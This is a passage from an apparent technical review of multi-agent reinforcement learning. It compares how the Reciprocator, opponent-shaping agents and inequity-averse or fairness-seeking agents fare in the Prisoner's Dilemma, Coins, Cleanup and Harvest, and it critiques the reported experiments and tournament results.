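It is less clear how the reward would work in larger groups. The published algorithm allows a separate balance with each partner, but an action such as cleaning the river helps everyone at once. If a Reciprocator owed help to one player and harm to another, cleaning would earn it a reward for helping the first and a penalty for helping the second. All the experiments had two players, so this conflict never arose.

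## Reciprocators against learners trained without the reward

Zhou and colleagues designed the Reciprocator to make selfish partners cooperate, and in 2024 they reported that it reached cooperation with every opponent they tried in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In another team's 2026 tournament of the same game, it finished seventh out of nine. The teams scored the agents differently, which explains part of the difference in results, but in the tournament the Reciprocator also failed to get a naive learner to cooperate reliably.

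### The 2024 opponents

Zhou and colleagues tested the Reciprocator against naive learners and three more sophisticated methods, which Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, describe:

- LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) assumes that its partner is a naive learner, predicts the partner's next update and chooses its own update to steer it.
- M-MAML (Multiagent Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning) looks for a starting policy that will earn the most over a long series of updates by both players.
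- M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping) treats each episode as one move in a larger game, and learns by trial and error which policy to play next.

LOLA needs access to its partner's parameters or must build a model of them. M-FOS can work without either, but it has to train over many complete training runs, with the partner starting from scratch each time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS learned to extort naive learners, making cooperation their best option while keeping most of the gains for itself.

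### Results in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Zhou and colleagues' full set of pairings used the exact version of the game, where mutual cooperation is worth −1 per round to each player and mutual defection −2. The last column shows what a naive learner earned against the same opponent:

| Opponent | Reciprocator's reward | Opponent's reward | Naive learner's reward against this opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
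| Naive learner | −1.03 | −1.06 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.05 | −1.08 | −1.52 |
| M-MAML | −1.05 | −1.13 | −1.28 |
| M-FOS | −1.06 | −0.98 | −1.88 |
| Another Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.06 | −1.06 |

The standard errors are all below 0.01. Zhou and colleagues call an outcome cooperative if both players earn more than −1.25 and their rewards differ by no more than 0.10. The Reciprocator was the only agent to meet this standard with every partner. It also earned more than a naive learner would have against each of the other four opponents, so the added reward increased its environment reward in those pairings.

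M-FOS scored slightly higher than the Reciprocator, by 0.08 points per round. A player who defects alone finishes the round 3 points ahead, so this gap means that M-FOS defected alone in about three more rounds per hundred than the Reciprocator did. Zhou and colleagues point out that M-FOS needed thousands of parallel training runs to achieve this.

Averaging each agent's results over the four other kinds of agent shows how much the choice of yardstick matters:

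| Agent | Its own average reward | Its partners' average reward |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | −0.87 | −1.38 |
| Reciprocator | −1.05 | −1.06 |
| LOLA | −1.11 | −1.19 |
| M-MAML | −1.27 | −1.05 |
| Naive learner | −1.44 | −1.06 |

M-FOS earned the most reward for itself, largely by exploiting naive learners and M-MAML. The Reciprocator earned the second most for itself, but it and its partners had the highest combined reward.

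### Results in Coins

In Coins, Zhou and colleagues paired a Reciprocator with a naive learner that used PPO. The naive learner's own coins came to make up a larger share of those it collected, about the same share as when it was paired with M-FOS. But it collected far more coins in total with the Reciprocator, and so more of its own. Zhou and colleagues take this as support for an earlier claim that M-FOS suppresses its partner's learning instead of shaping it. With the Reciprocator, both players collected coins at close to the best possible pace and earned a positive reward.

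The Reciprocator needed 32,000 steps to produce this behaviour, compared with 512,000 for M-FOS. These figures must be based on counting each batch of 2,048 parallel games as a single game, because one batch of 32-step games already contains 65,536 steps. If steps were counted the same way for both agents, the Reciprocator needed a sixteenth as much experience.

Two Reciprocators learned to collect their own coins and earned about 8 per 32 steps. The reported figure for LOLA with a model of its partner was about 2, and two M-FOS agents also did much worse than two Reciprocators. (A theft presumably cost the owner 2, as in the version of the game by Lu and colleagues, whose code Zhou and colleagues adapted for M-FOS.)

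Zhou and colleagues argue that the reciprocal reward does not simply turn Coins into a game where the players share the same goal. They point to an example run with two Reciprocators, in which the reciprocal reward soon shrank to a negligible fraction of the total. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reciprocal reward averages close to zero whenever both players are predictable, even if stealing a coin would still bring a large penalty.

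The Coins experiments also cover only one kind of opponent trained without the reward. Zhou and colleagues left out LOLA and M-MAML because earlier work had found that similar methods achieved little in this game. They report no games between a Reciprocator and M-FOS.

### Reproducing the Reciprocator

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the later tournament in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, a preprint that introduces an agent called DUOS. After each match, a small network uses DUOS's record of the match to adjust the agent's policy. The researchers trained this network in advance to maximise DUOS's reward over a long series of matches. They did not help design the Reciprocator, but they built the tournament to test DUOS, a rival to it.

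Before including an existing method, Lee and colleagues checked that they could reproduce its published behaviour, using a passing standard they had written down beforehand. For the Reciprocator in the Prisoner's Dilemma, at least five of eight training runs had to succeed in shaping the partner. None succeeded with the formula in the paper, but all eight did with the code that Zhou and colleagues had released, so Lee and colleagues used that version.

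They don't say which term differs between the formula and the code. The check supports the claim that a Reciprocator can shape a partner's behaviour, but someone who builds one from the paper alone may get an agent that can't do this. The incentives worked out above from the published formula may also differ somewhat from those of the agent that produced the results.

The check in Coins was inconclusive. Naive learners playing beside a Reciprocator took coins of their own colour 61.7% of the time on average, and all four runs passed the 52% threshold. But one of the two control runs, which had no Reciprocator, also passed it, at 53.1%. The effect is in the same direction as Zhou and colleagues' result, but two control runs are too few to show how much the share varies by chance.

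### The tournament results

In the games with a payoff table, each pair of agents played 50 matches of 20 rounds, starting from fresh policies and updating them between matches. Lee and colleagues call these 50 matches a lifetime. An agent's score is its own average reward over a lifetime, averaged across all opponents except copies of itself. The researchers then rescaled the scores in each game so that the best agent gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

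The field included several opponents that Zhou and colleagues had not used:

- M-FOS-H is a version of M-FOS that sees the moves of the last match instead of its partner's policy.
- SHAPER is related to M-FOS and acts on a memory of everything it has observed during the lifetime.
- COALA-PG is another agent trained in advance to influence learners. Lee and colleagues had to reconstruct it because its designers released no code.
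- LOLA-OM and POLA-OM are LOLA and a later refinement of it, each with a model of the partner fitted to the partner's moves.

The Reciprocator took part in four of the five games:

| Game | Reciprocator's average reward | Naive learner's average reward | Reciprocator's rank | Rescaled: Reciprocator | Rescaled: naive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.64 | 1.64 | 7th of 9 | 0.159 | 0.150 |
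| Chicken | 1.56 | 1.53 | 1st of 7 | 1.000 | 0.868 |
| Stag Hunt | 2.76 | 3.34 | 7th of 7 | 0 | 0.637 |
| Coins | −0.56 | −0.29 | 5th of 5 | 0 | 0.302 |

The Reciprocator therefore did about as well as a naive learner in the first two games and worse in the other two.

#### Prisoner's Dilemma

In this version, each player earns 3 per round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. The most surprising result came from the pairing with the naive learner, in which the Reciprocator earned 1.08 and the naive learner 1.93. Together they earned 3.01 out of a possible 6, and their individual scores imply that both defected in roughly two thirds of rounds. But in 2024, the same two kinds of agent had cooperated almost perfectly.

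This pairing also accounts for much of the Reciprocator's low rank. Most of the other entrants did very well against the naive learner, with DUOS earning 3.96 per round, M-FOS 3.88 and POLA-OM 3.75. Without everyone's matches against the naive learner, the Reciprocator's average rises to 1.72, tying it with SHAPER for third, behind DUOS at 1.93 and LOLA-OM at 1.83.

The pairing with LOLA-OM came closest to the 2024 results. The Reciprocator earned 2.47 and LOLA-OM 2.72, for a total of 5.19 out of 6.

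#### Chicken

In Chicken, two players drive towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. If both go straight, they crash and get nothing.

The Reciprocator came first in this game mainly by swerving. M-FOS and SHAPER almost always went straight, and the Reciprocator earned 0.82 against each of them, the score it would get by swerving about 82% of the time. Against it, M-FOS earned 3.23 and SHAPER 3.29. DUOS did not swerve against M-FOS and SHAPER, crashed in most rounds and earned about 0.1.

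The design of the reciprocal reward may explain why the Reciprocator didn't retaliate more. An opponent that always goes straight is completely predictable, so its measured influence is zero and it builds up no negative balance. The Reciprocator is then guided only by the environment reward, which favours swerving.

The first place is also fragile. The seven entrants' averages lay between 1.34 and 1.56, so rescaling stretched a difference of 0.22 to fill the range from 0 to 1. Lee and colleagues added SHAPER to this game only after computing the first set of scores. Without it, the Reciprocator came third of six, with a rescaled score of 0.502.

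#### Stag Hunt

In Stag Hunt, two players who both hunt the stag get 4 each. A player who hunts a hare while its partner hunts the stag gets 3, and the partner gets nothing. A player therefore gets 1 less by exploiting its partner than by cooperating, and the only reason not to hunt the stag is the risk that the partner won't.

Most entrants coordinated on the stag and averaged well over 3. The Reciprocator came last, and all six of its opponents earned less with it than with any other partner. It earned more than its partner in four of the six pairings, which is possible in this game only if it hunted the hare while its partner hunted the stag more often than the reverse.

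Lee and colleagues don't explain this result, but the weight on the reciprocal reward may be part of the reason. They used a weight of 5, as Zhou and colleagues did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the partner is hunting the stag, a Reciprocator that switches to the hare loses 1 and reduces its partner's reward by 4. If its influence balance is negative, it also earns a reciprocal reward of 5 × 4 = 20 times the size of the balance. Counting only the effects in that round, a balance of −0.05 is therefore enough to make up for the loss from punishing the partner. An early negative balance could then keep both players from coordinating.

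A positive balance would favour the stag just as strongly, so this can't be the whole explanation. But it shows how a reward meant for social dilemmas can interfere in a game where selfish players already cooperate.

#### Coins

The tournament version of Coins used a 3 × 3 board and lifetimes of only 16 episodes. The Reciprocator earned less than each of its four opponents. Against the naive learner, it averaged −0.27 per step while the naive learner averaged 0.26. The two averages sum to nearly zero, which is what two players get in total by collecting coins regardless of colour.

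This is weak evidence against the 2024 results. Lee and colleagues note that in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the Reciprocator's effect on its partner appeared only after about 25 episodes. They flag the Reciprocator's Coins score for this reason and report that leaving it out doesn't change the order of the other four entrants.

### Reciprocators with copies of themselves

Lee and colleagues also paired each entrant with a copy of itself, and rescaled the rewards in the same way:

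| Game | Two Reciprocators | Two naive learners |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.621 | 0.031 |
| Chicken | 0.804 | 0.848 |
| Stag Hunt | 0 | 0.101 |
| Coins | 0.954 | 0.900 |
| Average | 0.595 | 0.470 |

The Reciprocator came second among the five agents that played all four games, behind DUOS at 0.971. Its lead over the naive learner comes almost entirely from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where only DUOS did better. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that two Reciprocators cooperate in that game.

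The high score in Coins is weak evidence of cooperation. DUOS had the best result there, but two copies of it earned only about 0.01 per step, so a pair could score close to 1 while hardly cooperating. Zhou and colleagues' two Reciprocators earned about 0.25 per step, though they had much longer to learn.

### Why the two sets of results differ

Part of the difference comes from what each team measured. Zhou and colleagues looked at whether both players ended up cooperating, whereas Lee and colleagues scored each agent on its own reward, so an agent got no credit in the tournament for making its partner better off. The naive learner earned 1.93 when paired with a Reciprocator, compared with 1.08 with M-FOS and 0.90 with DUOS, the tournament winner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players' combined reward averaged 4.03 in pairs with a Reciprocator, the same as with DUOS and well above the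 3.26 with M-FOS.

A different measure can't explain everything, however. The Reciprocator came second on its own reward in the 2024 results too, and 4.03 is far below the 6 that a fully cooperative pair would earn.

The opponents were also harder, because the reciprocal reward can shape only a partner that learns from its rewards. M-FOS, M-FOS-H, SHAPER and COALA-PG all entered the tournament with pretrained, frozen networks. These agents can still react to a partner, but they no longer learn to repeat actions that brought them a high return.

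This doesn't apply to the naive learner, which learns from its returns. The most likely explanation for that pairing is a lack of time. In a lifetime of 50 matches, the Reciprocator can update its policy only about 50 times, whereas the sampled experiments in 2024 ran for hundreds of episodes. The score also averages over the whole lifetime, including the early matches, when neither agent has learned much.

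The naive learner also learned unusually fast. It calculated the exact direction to change its policy, and took steps 2.5 times as large as those of the fastest naive learner DUOS trained against. The Reciprocator had to estimate the direction from samples, and PPO limits how far its policy can move in each update. In each of Zhou and colleagues' versions of the game, by contrast, the two players used similar learning methods. A fast naive learner could settle on defection before the Reciprocator learns to punish it.

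The results for M-FOS suggest the same. In 2024, M-FOS apparently practised against the Reciprocator, but its advantage was equal to exploiting it in only about 3% of rounds. In the tournament, M-FOS had trained only against naive learners, yet its advantage of 1.06 per round was equal to exploiting the Reciprocator in about 21% of rounds. If the opponent's skill were the main factor, one would expect the larger advantage in 2024. Running several hundred matches between the same pairs would test whether the Reciprocator catches up, but Lee and colleagues don't report such a run.

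The Reciprocator scored low despite having extra information and practice, which should have favoured it. Lee and colleagues gave it the opponent's current policy after every match, and it also had access to the opponent's payoffs. Before each update, it played 2,048 practice matches that didn't count towards its score, or about 100,000 over a lifetime in which 50 matches counted. DUOS and SHAPER had none of this help.

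The practice matches replace the 2,048 parallel games on which Reciprocators trained in 2024. They improve the agent's estimates without giving it more updates. The practice was less accurate against opponents with a long memory, such as SHAPER, because the Reciprocator played against an approximation of the opponent that remembered only the previous round.

### Do Reciprocators resist exploitation?

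Zhou and colleagues claim that training the baseline on several past episodes makes a Reciprocator less susceptible to exploitation. Their evidence that it holds up against a stronger learner is the small margin by which M-FOS beat it. The tournament provides a broader test. The next table shows how much more each opponent earned per round than a naive learner and than a Reciprocator in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

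| Opponent | Lead over a naive learner | Lead over a Reciprocator |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 3.06 | 0.71 |
| M-FOS | 2.80 | 1.06 |
| POLA-OM | 2.49 | 1.04 |
| SHAPER | 1.96 | 0.56 |
| M-FOS-H | 1.30 | 0.87 |
| LOLA-OM | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| COALA-PG | 0.09 | 0.63 |

Six of the seven opponents had a smaller lead over the Reciprocator than over the naive learner, and the difference was large for those that were best at exploiting naive learners. An agent can guarantee itself at least 1 per round by always defecting. The naive learner earned less than this against DUOS, while the Reciprocator earned more than this against every opponent.

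Over these short lifetimes, the Reciprocator was harder to exploit than a naive learner but much easier to exploit than tit-for-tat, the strategy it is supposed to resemble. Tit-for-tat defects once for every defection it suffers, except one in the last round, so no opponent can finish a 20-round match more than 5 points ahead of it, or 0.25 per round. Only LOLA-OM's lead over the Reciprocator was that small. The naive learner, which could not plan an exploitation, led the Reciprocator by 0.85 per round.

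In Coins, it did worse than the naive learner even by the lower standard:

| Opponent | Naive learner's reward per step | Reciprocator's reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | −0.45 | −0.62 |
| SHAPER | −0.75 | −0.87 |
| DUOS | −0.22 | −0.48 |

These figures cover only 16 episodes, so they mostly describe an agent that has not yet learned to reciprocate. They still matter to anyone who wants to use a Reciprocator with unfamiliar agents, because an exploiter can do its damage before the Reciprocator learns.

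Lee and colleagues didn't vary the speed of the baseline either, so it is unclear whether a slow baseline contributes to the protection seen in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They trained opponents to exploit DUOS, but not the Reciprocator. Training DUOS against those opponents cut its measured exploitability in a zero-sum game from 0.376 to 0.144.

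## Inequity aversion as a substitute for reciprocity

An inequity-averse agent receives a penalty when its rewards differ from other players' rewards, so it doesn't need a formula for cooperation or an estimate of who helped whom. In 2018, a year before Eccles and colleagues introduced their imitators, Hughes and colleagues found that this penalty could make groups of learning agents cooperate in Cleanup and Harvest.

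### From single games to games in time

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the underlying model in 1999, and researchers have since used it to explain how people behave in laboratory games about sharing and trust. In a game with N players, player i's utility is:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the player's own payoff, and both sums run over the other players. The weight α sets the penalty for earning less than another player, and β sets the penalty for earning more. Hughes and colleagues compare these penalties to envy and guilt. Fehr and Schmidt expected α to be larger than β, since most people mind being behind more than being ahead.

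The formula doesn't work step by step in a longer game, because players collect rewards at different times. Two players who take turns eating apples would look unequal on every step. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards:

eᵢ(t) = γλ eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

The discount factor γ and a second factor λ determine how quickly old rewards fade. If γλ is 0.9, the smoothed reward is roughly what the player earned over the last ten steps. On every step, the agent receives its environment reward minus the two penalties, with smoothed rewards in place of payoffs. (The printed version of the β term has the wrong subscript, so that it appears to compare a player with itself.)

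The best results came from α = 5 and β = 0.05. β has a larger effect than its value suggests, because the agent receives the penalty again on each step until the difference fades. In a two-player game with γλ at 0.9, an apple that puts an agent ahead reduces its reward by 0.05 on the first step, 0.045 on the next and 0.5 in total, which is half the apple's reward. With α = 5, a partner that falls behind because of the same apple loses 50 in total.

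### A two-player example

Suppose an agent with α = 1 and β = 0.5 plays the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, and γλ is 0.9. In the first round the agent cooperates and its partner defects, so their smoothed rewards are 0 and 5.

By the second round, the partner's 5 has faded to 4.5. If both now cooperate, each gets 3 and the agent is behind by 3 to 7.5, so its reward after the penalty is 3 − 4.5 = −1.5. If the agent defects against a cooperating partner, it gets 5 and is ahead by 5 to 4.5, so its reward is 5 − 0.25 = 4.75. The table gives these values along with two other cases, counting only the penalty in the current round:

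| Situation | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Round 2, partner cooperates | −1.5 | 4.75 |
| Round 2, partner defects again | −9.5 | −3.5 |
| Round 3, partner cooperates, after the agent defected against a cooperating partner in round 2 | 2.78 | 2.28 |

The agent does best to defect once and then return to cooperation, as tit-for-tat would. Once the two players' payoffs are roughly equal, another defection would put the agent well ahead, and the inequity penalty would outweigh the extra payoff.

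The agent's return to cooperation depends on β. Without β, the agent would get 5 for defecting in the third round and 3 for cooperating. In a single round against a cooperator, the agent prefers to cooperate only if β is above (T − R)/(T − S), which is 0.4 with these payoffs. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) uses the same threshold for guilt in its analysis of the game.

The agent would defect in the second round even without α, because defecting also earns more from the environment. α matters when retaliating lowers the agent's own reward from the environment. In Harvest, a selfish agent gains nothing directly by giving up 1 reward to fine another player 50. But if α is 5 and the only other player is ahead by 1, the agent loses 5 per step and can stop the loss by giving up 1.

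### Comparing payoffs instead of conduct

Inequity aversion resembles reciprocity in this example because a player who defects alone in the Prisoner's Dilemma always comes out ahead, so the payoffs show who defected. In larger games, a player can be ahead or behind for reasons unrelated to how it treated others.

In Cleanup, players earn nothing while cleaning the river or standing idle. An inequity-averse agent eating apples gets the same penalty for being ahead of either player, although only the cleaner is helping the apples grow. The penalty also doesn't distinguish an unlucky cooperator who finds few apples from a defector who doesn't look for any. Likewise, the penalty for being behind is the same whether the richer player stripped a patch or started next to a dense one.

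Hughes and colleagues ran three small experiments that illustrate this, although they intended them to show that the agents behave like people. Two players sit in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button:

- In Take apples, the left room starts with twice as many apples as the right room. The player on the right can remove all the apples that the other has not yet eaten.
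- In Dictate apples, the player on the left starts with all the apples and can send the remaining ones to the other room.
- In Give apples, the player on the left again has twice as many apples and can add more to the other room at no cost to itself.

Selfish agents did not press the buttons. Agents averse to being behind pressed theirs in Take apples, although this earned them nothing and deprived a player who had done them no harm. Agents averse to being ahead pressed theirs in the other two games, even in Dictate apples, where it reduced their own reward. A reciprocating agent would have nothing to respond to in any of these games, because the other player had not made a choice that affected it.

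Like the matching reward, inequity aversion does not penalize players when everyone does equally badly. It can also make mutual defection harder to leave. With α = 5, a player who cooperates alone in the Prisoner's Dilemma is behind by 5, so it gets −25 instead of 0, while mutual defection still gives it 1.

### Which aversion helped in 2018

Hughes and colleagues tested the two aversions separately, in groups of five agents that used the A3C learning algorithm. Selfish A3C agents failed to cooperate in either game. The other results, which the paper presents mainly as learning curves, were:

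| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Averse to being ahead | Large improvement when all five had the penalty | Small improvement when all five had it |
| Averse to being behind | No improvement | Large improvement, even when only one of the five had it |

In the successful Cleanup groups, two of the five agents did most of the cleaning. An agent with more apples than the others could reduce its inequity penalty by cleaning, since this produced apples for them to eat. Agents averse to being behind had a reason to fine the players in the apple field, but players don't learn to clean from being fined.

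Fines worked well in Harvest. An agent that was behind fined players who were eating quickly, which discouraged overeating as it happened. Aversion to being ahead was less useful, because an agent's lead depended on where apples were growing and changed quickly.

However, the groups in Harvest lost much of their benefit to fines, even though they ate many more apples than selfish groups. In Cleanup, groups averse to being ahead avoided this loss, but most of their members needed to have the penalty for being ahead.

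A simple model in the paper's appendix helps explain why numbers matter. In the short term, each cooperator earns c and each defector earns a higher amount, d. If a fraction p of a large group cooperates, a defector is ahead of the group's average by p(d − c). An agent averse to being ahead therefore does better by cooperating only if:

β × p > 1

If β is 2 in this model (the paper swaps α and β in this appendix), at least half the group has to be cooperating before cooperation becomes attractive. With few cooperators, a defector is hardly ahead of anyone and gets almost no penalty. Hughes and colleagues argue that early learning tends to produce several cooperators in Cleanup but defectors in Harvest, so in Harvest agents that dislike being behind others have someone to fine.

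Delaying the penalties removed the benefit in both games, which supports the paper's view that inequity aversion works as an early warning. An agent that overeats gets ahead of the others immediately, so the penalty gives the learning algorithm a signal long before the apples run out.

### Players with unequal opportunities

Comparing rewards is especially misleading when players earn different amounts for the same behaviour. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player has a previous conviction and so always gets five extra years in prison:

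| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **First player defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

If the first player cooperates and the second defects, the first gets −3 and the second gets −5. The cooperator is ahead, so inequity aversion would penalize it for its advantage over the player who has just exploited it.

Demir and colleagues correct this by rescaling each player's rewards so that 0 is the worst that player can get and 1 is the best. The same outcome then becomes 0 for the cooperator and 1 for the defector. Mutual cooperation gives each player 0.67 and mutual defection gives each 0.33. In longer games, the agent sets each player's scale using the lowest and highest smoothed rewards that player has had so far.

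They also give each type of agent its own weight on the penalties, so that players with more influence can have a stronger incentive to be fair. Agents no longer receive everyone's rewards at every step. Instead, each agent learns how the players it can see are doing, and gets older estimates for the rest from those players.

The researchers compared these agents with selfish learners, the 2018 design and agents with a social value orientation, which are penalised when the ratio between their own and others' rewards departs from a target. They ran each method 10 times. In one version of Coins, one player earned 0.5 per coin and the other 1.5. The selfish learners took coins of either colour and averaged a return of about zero. The 2018 design led to some cooperation, but players, especially the one with higher rewards, kept taking the other's coins. With the three changes, both players learned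 to take only their own coins.

The 2018 design did worse in a version of Harvest where five agents earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. The low-reward agents stopped moving and left the remaining apples to the others. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the large penalty for earning less than other agents. With their settings (α = 3, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9), if every agent ate one apple every ten steps, a low-reward agent would lose about 1.5 per step to this penalty while earning 0.05 per step from apples.

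But each apple it ate would also reduce its later penalties by several times what the apple was worth. Stopping therefore looks like a failure to learn under a large penalty rather than the best response to it. With social value orientation, the low-reward agents learned to target the high-reward ones with a beam that removes players for 25 steps. The modified versions of both methods avoided these problems and produced more sustainable harvests.

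The experiments tested all three changes together, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the new scale. The researchers also chose the weights for each type by hand. In Coins, the weights multiplied the original penalties by 4 to 13.5.

The scale has its own weakness, because it depends on what a player has experienced. A player who has always been exploited may never have earned much, so even a small reward would be near the top of that player's range, and its partner would appear to be treating it well.

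### Doing without other players' rewards

The 2018 agents had access to everyone's smoothed rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) replaces these with estimates. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observation, action and next observation. It applies this model to the other players' observations and actions, in effect estimating what it would have earned in their place. Each agent therefore still needs access to the others' observations and actions during training.

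One version also estimates how well each player will do in future:

x = e + w × γ × V(next observation)

Here e is the player's estimated smoothed reward, V is the agent's own value function applied to what the other player observes next, and w puts the two parts on the same scale. Suppose w × γ is 0.1, an eater has a smoothed reward of 3, and a cleaner has 0. If the agent expects a future return of 10 from the eater's position and 30 from the cleaner's, their scores become 4 and 3. The gap shrinks from 3 to 1 because the cleaner gets credit for apples it should be able to eat later.

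Mohamed and colleagues compared these agents with selfish learners and with the 2018 design, using PPO for all of them. They tuned the settings on three training runs and then trained each method eight more times for 5 million steps. Averages per episode were:

| | Clean Up, five agents: total | Clean Up: poorest agent | Harvest, seven agents: total | Harvest: poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
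| Selfish | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimated rewards and look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0.3 |

In Clean Up, the agents using estimated rewards earned about 40% more than those using true rewards. They also shared the work fairly evenly, with the two poorest agents doing 51% of the cleaning, compared with 40% under an equal split. An altruistic reward that added the other players' average outcome produced a higher total of 1,530, but its poorest agent got nothing.

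The higher total probably came from the look-ahead rather than the estimates. The look-ahead roughly doubled the return of the agents that used estimates, so without it their return would have been lower than that of the agents with true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues think the true rewards made cleaners look too far behind. With a strong penalty for being ahead, the agents with true rewards stopped eating altogether, which made everyone equal, with zero reward, so the tuned version had only a weak penalty.

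In Harvest, the 2018 design produced a large negative total, which is possible only if agents fine each other heavily. The margin of error was ±4,576, so a few very bad runs may account for most of that total. The formula suggests how mutual fining could start. If one of two players with equal rewards fines the other, the target falls behind by 49, and with α = 5 it loses 245 on that step, which gives it a very strong incentive to fine the other player in return.

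This result doesn't necessarily contradict the 2018 result, since the learning algorithm, group size and tuning all differed. But it makes the earlier success in Harvest look less dependable. The agents with estimates avoided the fights because their tuned penalty for being behind was weaker. They earned slightly more in total than selfish agents, but their poorest member got almost nothing, so here inequity aversion left the group less equal than selfishness did.

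The look-ahead also failed when each agent could see only the 15 × 15 squares around it. In Clean Up, agents with estimated rewards earned 111 without the look-ahead and zero with it, while agents with true rewards fell from 573 to zero. The reward estimates were still accurate, with a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards. The look-ahead failed because agents had to judge the future from another agent's view of an unfamiliar part of the map.

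Smoothed rewards also reset each episode, so they don't reflect whether the same players lose out every time. Mohamed and colleagues demonstrate this in Escape Room, where at least three of five agents must pull a lever, losing 1 each, for the others to leave and earn 10 each. Inequity-averse agents reached the maximum total reward of 17, but the same three agents pulled the lever every time.

The researchers then gave each agent a record of everyone's average return over past episodes and reduced the rewards of agents that had been ahead. In all eight runs, the agents now shared the work of pulling the lever, and the poorest agent earned 1.27 per episode instead of losing 1. The group's total fell to 13.1 because the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was, so sometimes too few pulled the lever and sometimes more did than necessary.

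### Combining fairness with altruism

An agent averse to being behind can gain by making others poorer. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, avoid this by combining fairness with a preference for others to do well. (The preprint appeared in July 2026, but the paper's own reference gives 2022, so the experiments are probably older than the other two sets.) With two players, the agent maximises:

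u = (a × Rₛₑₗ𝒻^ρ + (1 − a) × Rₒₜₕₑᵣ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The two R terms are the players' future returns, a is the weight on the agent's own return, and ρ controls fairness. At ρ = 1 the formula is a simple weighted average, and lower values favour equal returns. In Cleanup, the researchers used a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. If the two players have 8 to divide, the agent's utility is:

| Agent's return | Partner's return | Utility |
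|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.42 |
| 0 | 8 | 1.34 |

The agent strongly dislikes either player getting nothing, but it prefers a 2–6 split in its partner's favour to an equal one.

Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup where half of all attempts to clean failed. They counted an agent as a cleaner if it tried to clean at least 50 times in a 1,000-step episode. Both agents became cleaners in 9 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for inequity-averse pairs and none for selfish pairs. Their total reward per step was 0.31, compared with 0.14 for inequity-averse pairs and 0.12 for selfish pairs. Pairs trained to maximise their total reward got 0.18, and one agent in each of these pairs did all the cleaning.

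The advantage was smaller in the normal version of the game. Both agents cleaned in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for inequity-averse pairs. In Harvest, agents with the combined preference earned 0.72 per step, while inequity-averse agents earned 0.43 and selfish ones 0.49. The Harvest comparison is weak evidence because it used only one random seed.

Wei and colleagues note that their agents tend not to punish free-riders. This follows from the formula, in which lowering a partner's positive return always lowers the agent's utility, no matter how badly the partner has behaved.

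### What a selfish partner gains

Hughes and colleagues describe agents averse to being ahead as "quite exploitable", since cooperation in Cleanup depended on every agent in the group having this aversion. We can learn little about exploitation from the later experiments, because all the agents in a group had the same kind of preference.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how the two aversions differ when a partner defects. Suppose one agent has only an aversion to being ahead, with β = 0.5, and another has only an aversion to being behind, with α = 5. In a single round, their rewards after penalties are:

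| Agent | Partner | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averse to being ahead | Cooperates | 3 | 2.5 |
| | Defects | 0 | 1 |
| Averse to being behind | Cooperates | 3 | 5 |
| | Defects | −25 | 1 |

The agent averse to being ahead cooperates with a cooperator. If the partner then starts defecting, the partner gets 5 per round instead of 3 until the agent changes its policy. The agent has no added penalty for being exploited, so its only incentive to stop cooperating is the ordinary gain of 1 per round. If it learns slowly, the partner could therefore get an extra 2 per round for a long time. Once the agent also defects, the partner gets 1 per round.

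A selfish partner can't exploit the agent averse to being behind, because that agent defects whether the partner cooperates or defects. The partner gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, so it has no reason to cooperate.

Fines make the difference larger. Suppose a selfish partner in Harvest takes an extra apple. An agent averse to being behind may give up 1 unit of reward to fine the partner 50, so the apple is worth taking only if the chance of a fine is below 2%. An agent averse to being ahead has a strong reason not to fine the partner. If the two players were level, a fine would put the agent 49 ahead, and with β = 0.05 and γλ = 0.9 it would lose 24.5 in penalties, in addition to the 1 it gave up. The partner can therefore expect to keep the apple's full reward.

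A selfish partner can avoid these fines by not collecting more reward than others, but that doesn't always require it to cooperate. In Harvest, eating fewer apples also helps preserve the supply, but in Cleanup, a partner can keep its reward low by standing idle and never cleaning the river.

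## Gifts and tokens that depend on a partner's behaviour

The agents described so far can affect a partner's reward only through moves the game already offers, such as taking its coin or fining it. Other agents can respond to a partner's behaviour by changing its reward directly. For example, an agent that benefits when a partner cleans the river can reward the partner for cleaning, even if the game has no move that would benefit the partner in return.

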